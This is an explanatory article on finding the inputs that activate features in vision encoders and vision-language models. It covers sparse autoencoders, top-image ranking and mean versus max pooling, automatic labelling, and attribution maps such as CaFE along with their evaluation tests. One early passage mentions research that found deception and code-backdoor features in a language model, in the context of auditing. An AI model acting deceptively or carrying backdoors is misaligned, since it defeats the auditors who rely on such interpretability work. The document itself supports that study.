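# Finding the inputs that activate a feature in vision-language models and sparse autoencoders

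## What a feature is and what it means for an input to activate it

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A feature is a single quantity taken from these lists, either the value of one unit or the extent to which a list, treated as a vector, points in a particular direction. A feature's activation is its value on a given input. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, try to infer what a feature stands for from the images or texts that give it a high activation. If the activation is high on photographs of parrots and near zero on everything else tested, "parrots" is a reasonable first guess.

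Some definitions are stricter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" only for a structure in the network's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. The looser definition is more convenient while the concept is still unknown, because a researcher can pick a feature first and then investigate whether it represents anything.

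Other work relies on the guess about what a feature represents. An auditor may want to know whether a model contains features for deception or for backdoors in code. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found both in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. Someone debugging a bird classifier may suspect that its output depends on a patch of colour. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested such suspicions by altering features for bird markings and watching the predicted species change. Another use is steering, which means changing a feature's value inside the network to change the output. *TORINO* (2026) also mentions erasing concepts from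 image generators and stopping chatbots from describing objects that a picture does not contain. All of these uses depend on the feature being labelled correctly; an auditor with a wrong label, for example, would look for the wrong thing.

### From pixels to patch vectors

Many image models are vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, called patches, and processes them as a language model processes tokens (words or pieces of words). There are $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches has 196. Each of these patches holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values. A learned matrix maps these values to a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes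 the patch's position. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence and uses its final state as a summary of the whole image.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already at each position, and this running total is the residual stream.

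Attention spans the whole image from the first layer, so the vector at a patch showing a dog's ear can carry information about a leash in the far corner. A high activation at one patch therefore only suggests where in the image the cause lies. A feature also has a separate value at every patch, 196 in the example above, so deciding whether a whole image activates the feature requires a rule for combining those values. The simplest rule is to take the maximum.

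### Joining images to text

A vision-language model (VLM) handles images and text together. One example is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each followed by a linear map that brings its output into a shared space. There the model compares an image with a caption by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A training batch of $N$ image-caption pairs contains $N^2$ possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the $N$ true ones and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions in its batch. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a parrot and the words "a photo of a parrot" point in similar directions,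 which makes it possible to search images by typing. Training directly compares images with text only in this final space, so a feature found in the middle layers of the image encoder does not come with a description in words.

Chatbots that accept images, by contrast, usually have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In LLaVA, an early and much-studied example (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), the encoder is CLIP's vision transformer and the projector was originally a single matrix $W$. The projector turns the patch vectors $Z_v$ into "visual tokens" $H_v = W Z_v$, which are the same length as the language model's word vectors. In a later LLaVA, 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, which the language model receives in one sequence with the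 user's text (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). Qwen 2.5 VL uses a small MLP as its projector and, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), likewise puts the results into the context like the vectors of any other token.

Some models compress the image before it reaches the language model. Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Each visual token then covers a block of four by four patches, or 56 by 56 pixels, which makes it harder to trace a feature inside the language model to a small detail. The value of a feature read at the text positions can depend on the image and the wording of the question together, so its input includes both.

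### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual units of the network, are the obvious candidates for features. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has twelve layers with 3,072 MLP units each, for a total of 36,864 neurons, and each neuron has a value at every patch. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if each neuron responded to one visual property. Some come close. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that the images that activate neuron 624 most strongly show butterflies. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues show a CLIP unit whose top images range from cellphones to rulers. *Toy Models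 of Superposition* notes that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1.

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to encode more concepts than it has dimensions, and any single coordinate would then partly reflect several concepts. But the concepts would also interfere with one another, because the presence of one slightly raises or lowers the readings for others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this interference stays tolerable if only a few concepts are present in any one input, because most of the concepts that could interfere are then absent.

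Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove superposition. Some polysemanticity also comes from the choice of axes. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate its axes without changing the computation. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, with or without superposition.

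### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that no neuron matches, one has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for this purpose on a large collection of vectors from one place in the model under study. It rewrites each vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

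$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each entry $z_i$ of the code is a latent, and its value is the latent's activation. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training makes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping most latents at zero. The function $\sigma$ has a large part in the second task, and three versions are common:

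- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, which drives most of them there.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero, with a penalty during training on the number of active latents.

A small case shows what the choice does. Take vectors with two entries, three latents and no biases, and let the rows of the encoder, which also serve as the columns of the decoder, be

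$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad w_3 = (-0.8,\,0.6).$$

Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so this is superposition in miniature. Suppose a patch gives $x = (2, 0)$, which is two units of $w_1$ and nothing else. Before $\sigma$ acts, the latents read

$$1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 0 = 2, \qquad 0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 0 = 1.2, \qquad -0.8 \cdot 2 + 0.6 \cdot 0 = -1.6.$$

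The 1.2 is pure interference: latent 2 has a positive reading only because its direction overlaps with $w_1$.

| Activation function | Latents 1, 2, 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 1.2, 0 | (2.72, 0.96) | 1.44 |
| ReLU with an encoder bias of −1.2 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 1.44 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |

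Plain ReLU keeps the false reading. A negative bias removes it but also reduces the true reading by the size of the bias. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to address this problem, which it does by determining whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active.

Consider a second patch, $x = (0.72, 0.96)$, which is 1.2 units of $w_2$. The readings are 0.72, 1.2 and 0, and TopK keeps latent 2 at 1.2. Latent 2 had the same reading on the first patch, but TopK set it to zero because latent 1 was larger. Under TopK, whether an input activates a latent therefore depends on what else the input contains. A fixed threshold on latent 2 treats the two patches alike. A threshold of 1.5 misses the second patch, which does contain $w_2$, and a threshold of 1 wrongly admits the first. Because the dependence between latents is awkward in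 practice, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes training with TopK and then switching to a JumpReLU threshold, so that each latent can be computed on its own.

Real SAEs are much larger (Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4), and researchers disagree about how interpretable the latents are. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar its activating images are. Even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had coordinates, about 90 per cent of the latents scored better than the original units. However, those units were coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or of its final output, which makes them a weak baseline, at least for the residual stream. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several standard measures of interpretability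 for vision SAEs and found that they did not correlate with one another. The latents an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

### Three questions about one feature

A phrase like "the parrot feature" combines separate claims about which inputs activate the feature, what those inputs have in common, and what the feature does in the rest of the network.

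Researchers find which inputs activate a feature by measuring its activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Photographs of the bridge also activate it, although the sparse autoencoder was trained only on text.

Researchers must infer what the inputs have in common, and usually several answers fit. Pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, share a colour, a shape, a stretch of water and a city. An explanation is a short description of what the feature responds to, and it also implies how the feature will behave on inputs nobody has looked at. It can be wrong in two ways. The feature may be active where the description does not apply, which is a failure of specificity, or inactive where it does, which is a failure of sensitivity.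 Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a language model judge activating texts, but reported more difficulty with sensitivity. Failures of sensitivity do occur, because latents can have odd gaps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word already includes part of the first latent's direction.

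A list of the inputs that activate a feature doesn't show what causal effect the feature has downstream. A feature could track sand in photographs perfectly while no later layer uses it. Testing for an effect requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch vector $x$, store the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, change one latent, decode, add $e$ back, and compare the network's output with the original. Because they restore the error, any difference in the output comes from the changed latent and not from the SAE's imperfections. Pach and colleagues did something similar to LLaVA, setting one latent to a chosen value at every patch of the vision encoder. This inserted or suppressed the matching concept in the chatbot's answers without changing the language model.

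A latent's activation on a given input is easy to compute by running the network up to the right layer and applying the encoder. Finding the input that activates a latent most is easy only when the input is a vector at that layer. If the biases are zero, then among all vectors $x$ of a given length, the one that activates latent $i$ most points along row $i$ of the encoder. But nobody can look up which image produces that vector, or whether any image does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ such images. Nearly all of them look like random noise, but no one has a list of the rest, and the 400 million images used to train CLIP are a tiny fraction of them.

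Claims that a feature is inactive are therefore always relative to some sample of inputs. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as "dead" if it was never active over ten million tokens, and by that test about 65 per cent of the 34 million latents in their largest SAE were dead. Some of them might have been active on the next ten million. To find inputs that activate a feature, researchers either run the model on a finite collection of inputs, called the probe dataset, or construct inputs for the purpose. The make-up of the probe dataset influences what they find.

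## Ranking a dataset by activation

The usual way to find out what activates a feature is to run a large set of images through the model and look at the ones that activate it most. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure for the latents of an SAE on a vision encoder in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They apply the SAE at every patch of each image, pool a latent's activations over the patches into one score per image, and sort the images by this score to get the top $k$.

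```
for each image I in the probe dataset:
    X = patch vectors for I at the chosen layer
    Z = SAE_encode(X)                  # rows: patches, columns: latents
    for each latent i:
        score[i][I] = pool(Z[:, i])    # for example, mean or maximum

for each latent i:
    top[i] = the k images with the highest score[i]
```

A single pass over the dataset covers every latent. Without the encoding step, the same code works for neurons. The number $k$ is usually small. Ferrando and colleagues keep five images for each latent, and Chiaburu and colleagues keep ten. A person or a language model then looks for what those images have in common.

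It helps to store the activations at individual patches too, so that you can later change the pooling rule or check where in an image a latent was active, but this takes a lot of space. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran 46,684 images through a version of LLaVA with 576 visual tokens per image and an SAE with 131,072 latents. A full table of activations would have about 3.5 trillion entries. Their TopK SAE leaves at most 256 latents active at each token, so they could store only those activations, about 6.9 billion values, without losing any information.

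### Mean or maximum

The choice of pooling function can reverse a ranking. For example, Gemma 3's encoder divides each image into 4,096 patches. If a latent has an activation of 8 at one patch of the first image and zero at the rest, but 0.01 at every patch of a second image, max pooling ranks the first image higher and mean pooling ranks the second higher.

| Image | Mean | Maximum | Softmax-weighted mean |
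|---|---|---|---|
| One patch at 8, the rest at 0 | 0.002 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Every patch at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first image is far ahead when images are ranked by maximum activation, but ranking by the mean puts it behind an image in which the latent is barely active anywhere. A single patch would need an activation of about 41 for the means to be equal. The last column shows a compromise that weights each patch by the exponential of its activation, so that strong patches count for more.

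The mean equals the share of patches at which the latent is active multiplied by its average activation at those patches. Ranking by the mean therefore tends to surface things that fill the frame, such as sky, grass or an animal in close-up. The maximum doesn't depend on area, so ranking by it can surface a small object in a corner, but also an irrelevant image with one odd patch. The mean also depends on the number of patches. With 196 patches instead of 4,096, an image with a single active patch at 8 has a mean of 0.041, which would put it ahead of the uniform image.

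Most of the work on vision SAEs uses the mean. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as typical, and both Zhang and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues rank images by it. A related task provides some evidence in its favour. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained a model to predict the features of a whole image from the pooled features of its patches. They then checked whether the links it had learned matched the known parts of 11 kinds of object, such as the head, wings and tail of a bird. Mean pooling reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) of 0.893, while maximum pooling reached only 0.36 because it missed many of the true links. But this result doesn't settle which rule is better for finding the images that best reveal a patch feature, which is a different task from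 predicting whole-image features. Both rankings use the same patch activations, so producing both takes almost no extra computation, and a feature whose two lists look unrelated is worth examining more closely.

### Ranking patches instead of images

Neither rule works well in the early layers of a vision transformer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-annotated SAE features, taken from every layer of three vision transformers. Early features are often active at only a few patches of an image, and sometimes at just one, so even if the ranking finds the right image, a viewer can't tell which patch matters. The paper therefore also ranks individual patches. At that scale, early features that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to have consistent meanings.

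One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners. It is active when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid and inactive when the corner is split across several patches. A list of whole images would not show this difference, because almost any photograph of a building or a piece of furniture contains both kinds of corner.

Ranking patches means skipping the pooling step and sorting every patch of every image in a single list. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) keeps the nine highest patches for each feature and uses Gemma 3 to caption them. All nine could come from near-identical images, or even from a single image, unless the code limits how many it takes from each. Also, because attention moves information between patches, a feature may be active at a patch because of content elsewhere in the image.

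Comparing activations patch by patch can also correct a feature's label. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method for naming features, compares a feature's activations on whole images with how well each image matches each word in a list. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that a feature for licence plates may then be labelled "car", because photographs of licence plates usually show cars too. In their version, a second model estimates how well each word matches each location in an image, and the feature gets the word whose scores agree best with its activations across all images and locations.

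Some features respond to a location in the frame regardless of what is there, and their top patches may look nothing like one another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* identifies them from how often a latent is active at each position. Let $f_p$ be the share of images in which the latent is active at position $p$, $f$ its average over all $T$ positions, and

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

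The score is zero if the latent is active equally often at every position. If the latent is active only on the bottom row of a 14 by 14 grid, and on that whole row in every image, the score is about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The paper counts any latent that scores above 0.05 as a position detector. The frequencies come from the same pass over the dataset, so the test needs no new images.

### What a pass over the dataset costs

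The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* estimates the cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Processing one token takes about two of them for each parameter of the model. For $N$ images of $T$ tokens each, the pass over the dataset costs roughly

$$N \cdot T \cdot 2\,(P_{\text{model}} + P_{\text{SAE}}),$$

where $P_{\text{SAE}}$ is the length of the model's vectors times the number of latents. Getting a language model to describe one feature from its top $k$ images costs another

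$$2\,P_{\text{model}}\,(T_{\text{prompt}} + k\,T + T_{\text{answer}}).$$

If we ignore the SAE and the words of the prompt and answer, which take comparatively little compute, a pass over the dataset takes $N/k$ times as much compute as describing one feature. With 50,000 images and $k = 5$, the pass takes as much compute as describing 10,000 features. Ferrando and colleagues' SAE has 8,192 latents, so describing all of them would take about as much compute as the pass. For someone describing only a handful, nearly all of the compute would go to the pass.

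The formula overestimates the compute that the pass needs for features in the vision encoder. It uses the parameter count of the whole vision-language model for every image, but these features depend only on the encoder. In Gemma 3, the encoder has 400 million parameters, while the full model that Ferrando and colleagues used has 27 billion.

This saving isn't available for features inside the language model, whose inputs have to include text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied the smaller Gemma 3 4B using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Their probe dataset had 18,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, 10,000 images from a visual question dataset, and 10,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens each. Computing the activations of about 1,000 features on this dataset took 20 hours on an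 Nvidia H100 GPU.

The model has 163,840 latents in each of 34 layers, or about 5.6 million in all. If the time grew in proportion to the number of latents, covering them all would take more than 100,000 hours. The real figure would be lower because one run of the model can give activations for many latents, but Yang and colleagues didn't attempt it. Instead, they trace how the model arrives at one answer, which gives a graph of the features involved, usually fewer than 2,000 after pruning, and they compute activations only for those. But each new question brings new features and requires another long run.

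They also found that a few well-chosen images can help more than the general dataset. When they traced the model's response to a picture of a sea otter, the 28,000 general images left the meaning of one feature uncertain. Adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the feature much easier to interpret and required negligible extra computation. For other graphs, they collected between 20 and 100 images from the internet on the subject of the picture they were studying.

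Yang and colleagues judged the gain in clarity themselves and did not support it with a score. If all the added images show sea otters, they can reveal which aspect of a sea otter matters, such as the face, the fur or the water around it, but not whether the feature is specific to sea otters. Yang and colleagues observed that some features in the higher layers are also active for seals and beavers, so a small set that included these animals would be more informative than one of only sea otters.

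### Reading the top images

Thousands of latents have too many top images for people to look through by hand, so Zhang and colleagues used LLaVA-OV-72B, a vision-language model with about nine times as many parameters as the one under study. For each latent, they took the five images with the highest mean activation, blacked out everything except the most active patches, and prompted the larger model to describe what the visible parts had in common. For one latent, the answer was French fries. If the model found no common pattern, it could reply that it was unable to produce an explanation.

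Zhang and colleagues checked the labels on 5,000 latents. A segmentation model outlined whatever matched the label in each image. They then compared the outline with the latent's active patches using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. A low IoU doesn't always mean a bad label. A latent for written words scored only 0.10, though they considered its description accurate.

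GPT-4o, the automatic judge, accepted 89 per cent of the labels in 600 test cases, while human reviewers accepted 75 per cent in a sample of 60. The gap was widest for object parts (90 against 60 per cent) and colours (92 against 60). Random images are also a weak baseline, and the IoU scores come from the same five images that produced the labels. The results therefore support the claim that the labels usually describe the top images, but not that they predict the latent's activation on other images.

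Even a correct description of the top images can miss the feature. If all five photographs show a bird on a branch, a language model will tend to mention the bird, although the feature may respond to the branch. Ferrando and colleagues compared labels from top images with labels from steering. To steer, they added the latent's direction to the encoder's vectors for a blank white image and prompted the model to say what was in the image. They then examined the 300 latents where the two methods' IoU scores differed most. For InternVL3, 125 of these latents had a steering label describing the background but a label naming an animal when the explainer was given the top images overlaid with an activation heatmap. When they blacked out the inactive patches instead, the number fell to 19.

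Those 300 latents are the extreme cases, so the rate among all latents is probably much lower. The comparison also assumes that the steering labels were right. Still, the heatmaps and the blacked-out versions used the same top images, which means that much of the error came from how the images were presented rather than from the ranking. Locating the part of an image responsible for an activation is a separate problem from ranking the images.

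### Ranking words and images together

If a feature has a value on text as well as on images, one can also rank words by that value, and the top words may serve as a label without help from a language model. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trains a CLIP model for which this works. It expands the space that images and text share to 55,296 coordinates and sets negative values to zero. In the version used for interpretation, fewer than one coordinate in 200 is active on a typical input. Each image or word has a single vector in this space, so there are no patches to pool.

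The word list merged the first word from each set of synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, with the 20,000 most common English words, for a total of 98,619. These words and 80,000 random images were then ranked for every feature. The top words and top images usually matched. The images for a "dog" feature included photographs, abstract logos and pictures of text.

The two lists can also complement each other. For a feature that Qin and colleagues call "British", the top images show currency, buildings and food, while the top words are mostly city names. Someone who saw only the words might conclude that the feature stands for British cities, but the images make the broader reading more plausible.

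Ranking the same inputs at several points in training showed that a feature's label may be accurate for only one version of a model. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another responded at first to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally responded to the dog rose as well as its hips.

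The method depends on features that respond to both images and text. Sparse CLIP has such features because its training compares images and text in these same coordinates. Qin and colleagues report that Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the shared space of ordinary CLIP and found that most latents were active only for images or only for text. Ranking words for an image-only latent returns nothing useful. Qin and colleagues also caution that their findings about Sparse CLIP don't transfer directly to existing versions of CLIP.

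In a chatbot, an SAE can cover visual tokens and text tokens with a single set of latents. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained such SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They reused the images of Zhang and colleagues and had another model write a one-sentence caption for each, which gave them a text to go with every picture. They rank the texts by activation alone, but for images they use

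$$\Psi = \bar{z} \times \text{IoU},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the latent's mean activation on the image. To get the second factor, they divide the image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend to one another, and take the best IoU between the latent's active patches and any one region. An image with a mean activation of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.2 scores 0.18, and falls behind one with a mean of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.8, which scores 0.40.

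A latent interpreted as rice illustrates the reason for the weighting. Of three example images, the one with the highest activation shows a shelf whose background is similar in colour to rice. Its active patches overlap poorly with any region, so the weighting moves it down the list, and the language model gets clearer images to describe.

But the shelf is a spurious result only if the latent stands for rice. If it stands for a pale colour, the shelf is the most informative of the three images, and the weighting hides it. The score suits features for whole objects but works against features for textures, colours or anything else that occurs in scattered patches.

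Liao and colleagues also use the regions to train the SAE. One penalty discourages a latent from being active in several regions of the same image, and another limits how many latents are active within each region. At layer 15, the average best overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement is expected, since the overlap is measured against regions drawn in the same way as those used in training.

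Their method of interpreting the results doesn't depend on this training. One model describes each masked image separately, and a second looks for a common theme in the descriptions. At layer 5, this two-step procedure produced a usable summary for 98.8 per cent of latents, against 66.4 per cent when a single model did everything in one step. Those figures measure how often the procedure gave an answer, not how often the answer was right.

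### Inputs that are not in the dataset

Sorting always returns $k$ images, even if nothing in the dataset resembles what the feature represents. If a latent is never active, all its scores are zero and the top $k$ images are arbitrary. Such dead latents are easy to detect. Ferrando and colleagues found about 500 among the 8,192 latents in their SAE for Gemma 3 and excluded them.

It is harder to notice when a latent is active on the wrong things. If the images used for the David Beckham feature had included no pictures of him, the top of the list might have shown other footballers or men with similar beards, and "footballer" or "beard" would have looked like a good label. The activations would have been lower than on a picture of Beckham, but no one would have known that without a picture of him for comparison.

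A larger or more varied probe dataset makes such gaps less likely, but it can't reveal a feature for which the SAE has no latent. Ferrando and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet, and they note that its latents seem to reflect what is common there, such as people, animals and natural scenes. If the vision encoder represents something that ImageNet lacks, the SAE may have no latent for it.

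## Finding the part of an image that causes the activation

Even when the probe dataset contains the right images, each image shows many things that could cause the activation. Looking at the patches where the latent is most active narrows these down only if the activation is in the same patches as its cause. It may not be, because attention moves information between patches.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) call a feature localized if its most active patches coincide with what it seems to represent, and non-localized if they are scattered over the image. They trained an SAE on each layer of a CLIP encoder and found both kinds. At layer 22, a latent for human faces is active on faces. Another latent from the same layer, which they call "Despair", is most active on a patch of bare floor in the background of a picture that also contains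 spilled pills, so cropping the picture to that patch would show only floor.

### Tracing an activation back to the input

Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), gives every input patch $p$ a score $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ for its contribution to the activation $z_k$ of latent $k$ on image $I$. The resulting map is the latent's effective receptive field on that image:

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}.$$

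The scores come from an attribution method, which divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Such methods usually explain a classifier's prediction, but they work for any number the network computes, including a latent's activation. Han and colleagues prefer AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. It divides the latent's activation among the coordinates of the SAE encoder's input vector, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each coordinate's share among the values in the layer below that produced it, and continues down to the input patches.

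The patch where a latent is active can contribute little to its activation. As a simplified example, suppose the latent is active at a floor patch whose own vector contributes 1 unit. Attention also adds 60 per cent of a 10-unit contribution from the pills and 20 per cent of a 5-unit contribution from a face. The activation recorded at the floor patch is $1 + 6 + 1 = 8$, but the floor accounts for only an eighth of it, and the pills account for three quarters. In a real transformer, the attention weights also depend on the image, and nonlinear steps come between the image and the latent. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle these complications.

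On the real image, the map highlights the pills. Han and colleagues add that the latent is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face occur together, but the map can't be used to confirm this. Even if it highlighted both regions, the latent might need both, or either might be enough. Testing this would require comparing the image with versions that have only the pills or only the face (minimal pairs).

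Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, interpret one latent at layer 22 as "three". It is active at seemingly arbitrary patches, but its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The method also works for latents that are active only at the class token, which has no location in the image. For one of these, the maps cover green regions across the whole scene.

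Han and colleagues estimated how common non-localized features are by examining 100 latents at each of several layers and counting those whose most active patches did not match their maps. They found 14 at layer 22 and hardly any below layer 9, and those few were all class-token features. A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error (roughly 9 to 22 per cent at layer 22), and the count relies on human judgement and on the maps being right. Still, the trend is what one would expect if attention mixes in more of the image at each layer.

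### Does the map show the cause?

Han and colleagues check their maps with an insertion test. They start with a blank image, add patches from the original, highest-scoring first, and plot how quickly the activation returns. A larger area under the curve means the method put the important patches first. The baseline adds patches in order of the latent's own activation. They also compare AttnLRP with three other ways of scoring patches: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one) and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by hiding different combinations of patches.

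Han and colleagues ran the test at layers 9, 16 and 22 and present the results as curves. AttnLRP recovered the activation fastest, with integrated gradients close behind. They describe the advantage over the activation baseline as large overall but modest for localized features. The baseline is weak for non-localized latents, where the difference matters most, because it begins by inserting patches like the floor. Beating it is good evidence that the active patches aren't the whole cause, but weaker evidence that the map is correct. The comparison with KernelSHAP is more informative because KernelSHAP hides parts of the image, although its accuracy depends on how many combinations it tries.

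Han and colleagues explain that they left out the reverse test, deleting patches from the full image, because removing the patches ranked first by any of the methods immediately reduced the activation to zero. This complicates the claim that the pills are the cause and the floor is not, because deleting the most active patches also removes the activation. The floor may matter only as a place for the latent to be active, but the activation there still depends on it. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It changes "Causal" in the method's name to "Concept-Anchored", calls the insertion test a proxy and states that the method does not formally identify causes.

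*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) studies how the results of the insertion and deletion tests depend on what fills the missing parts of the image. For example, take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ with input $x = (1, 5)$. Setting an input to zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks more important. Neither answer is wrong, but they favour different attribution methods.

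In tests on an image classifier, Picard and colleagues found that the choice of filling changed the deletion ranking a great deal and the insertion ranking much less. But the insertion test's stability is partly misleading, because 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike those the model normally handles. CaFE's test has the same weakness, because a latent may respond differently to a few patches on a blank canvas than to a photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that a method that directly optimises the insertion score can do very well by triggering computations that the intact image does not support. CaFE doesn't optimise the score, but the result shows that a high score doesn't prove that the map is correct.

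The choice of attribution method also matters. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows different methods highlighting different pixels for the same vision transformer and image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that the ranking depended on both the network and the measure of quality. Some methods that did best when compared with bounding boxes lost their advantage when compared with the object's exact outline. These comparisons concern predicted classes, so they don't show which method is best for SAE latents, but they give little reason to trust a single map.

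Even with a single method, researchers may have to choose how to combine scores. AttnLRP gives each input patch a list of positive and negative scores, which have to be reduced to one number. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one patch has scores of 1 and −1 and another has two scores of 0.4. Adding the scores ranks the second patch higher, while adding their absolute values ranks the first higher.

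| Way of combining | Scores 1 and −1 | Scores 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 1.41 | 0.57 |

Kim and colleagues use the last of these, which ranks the patch whose contributions cancel out above the one that consistently raises the activation. A sensible precaution is to compute maps with two methods, find the region where they agree, cover it with something plausible, and measure the activation again.

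### Local and global features

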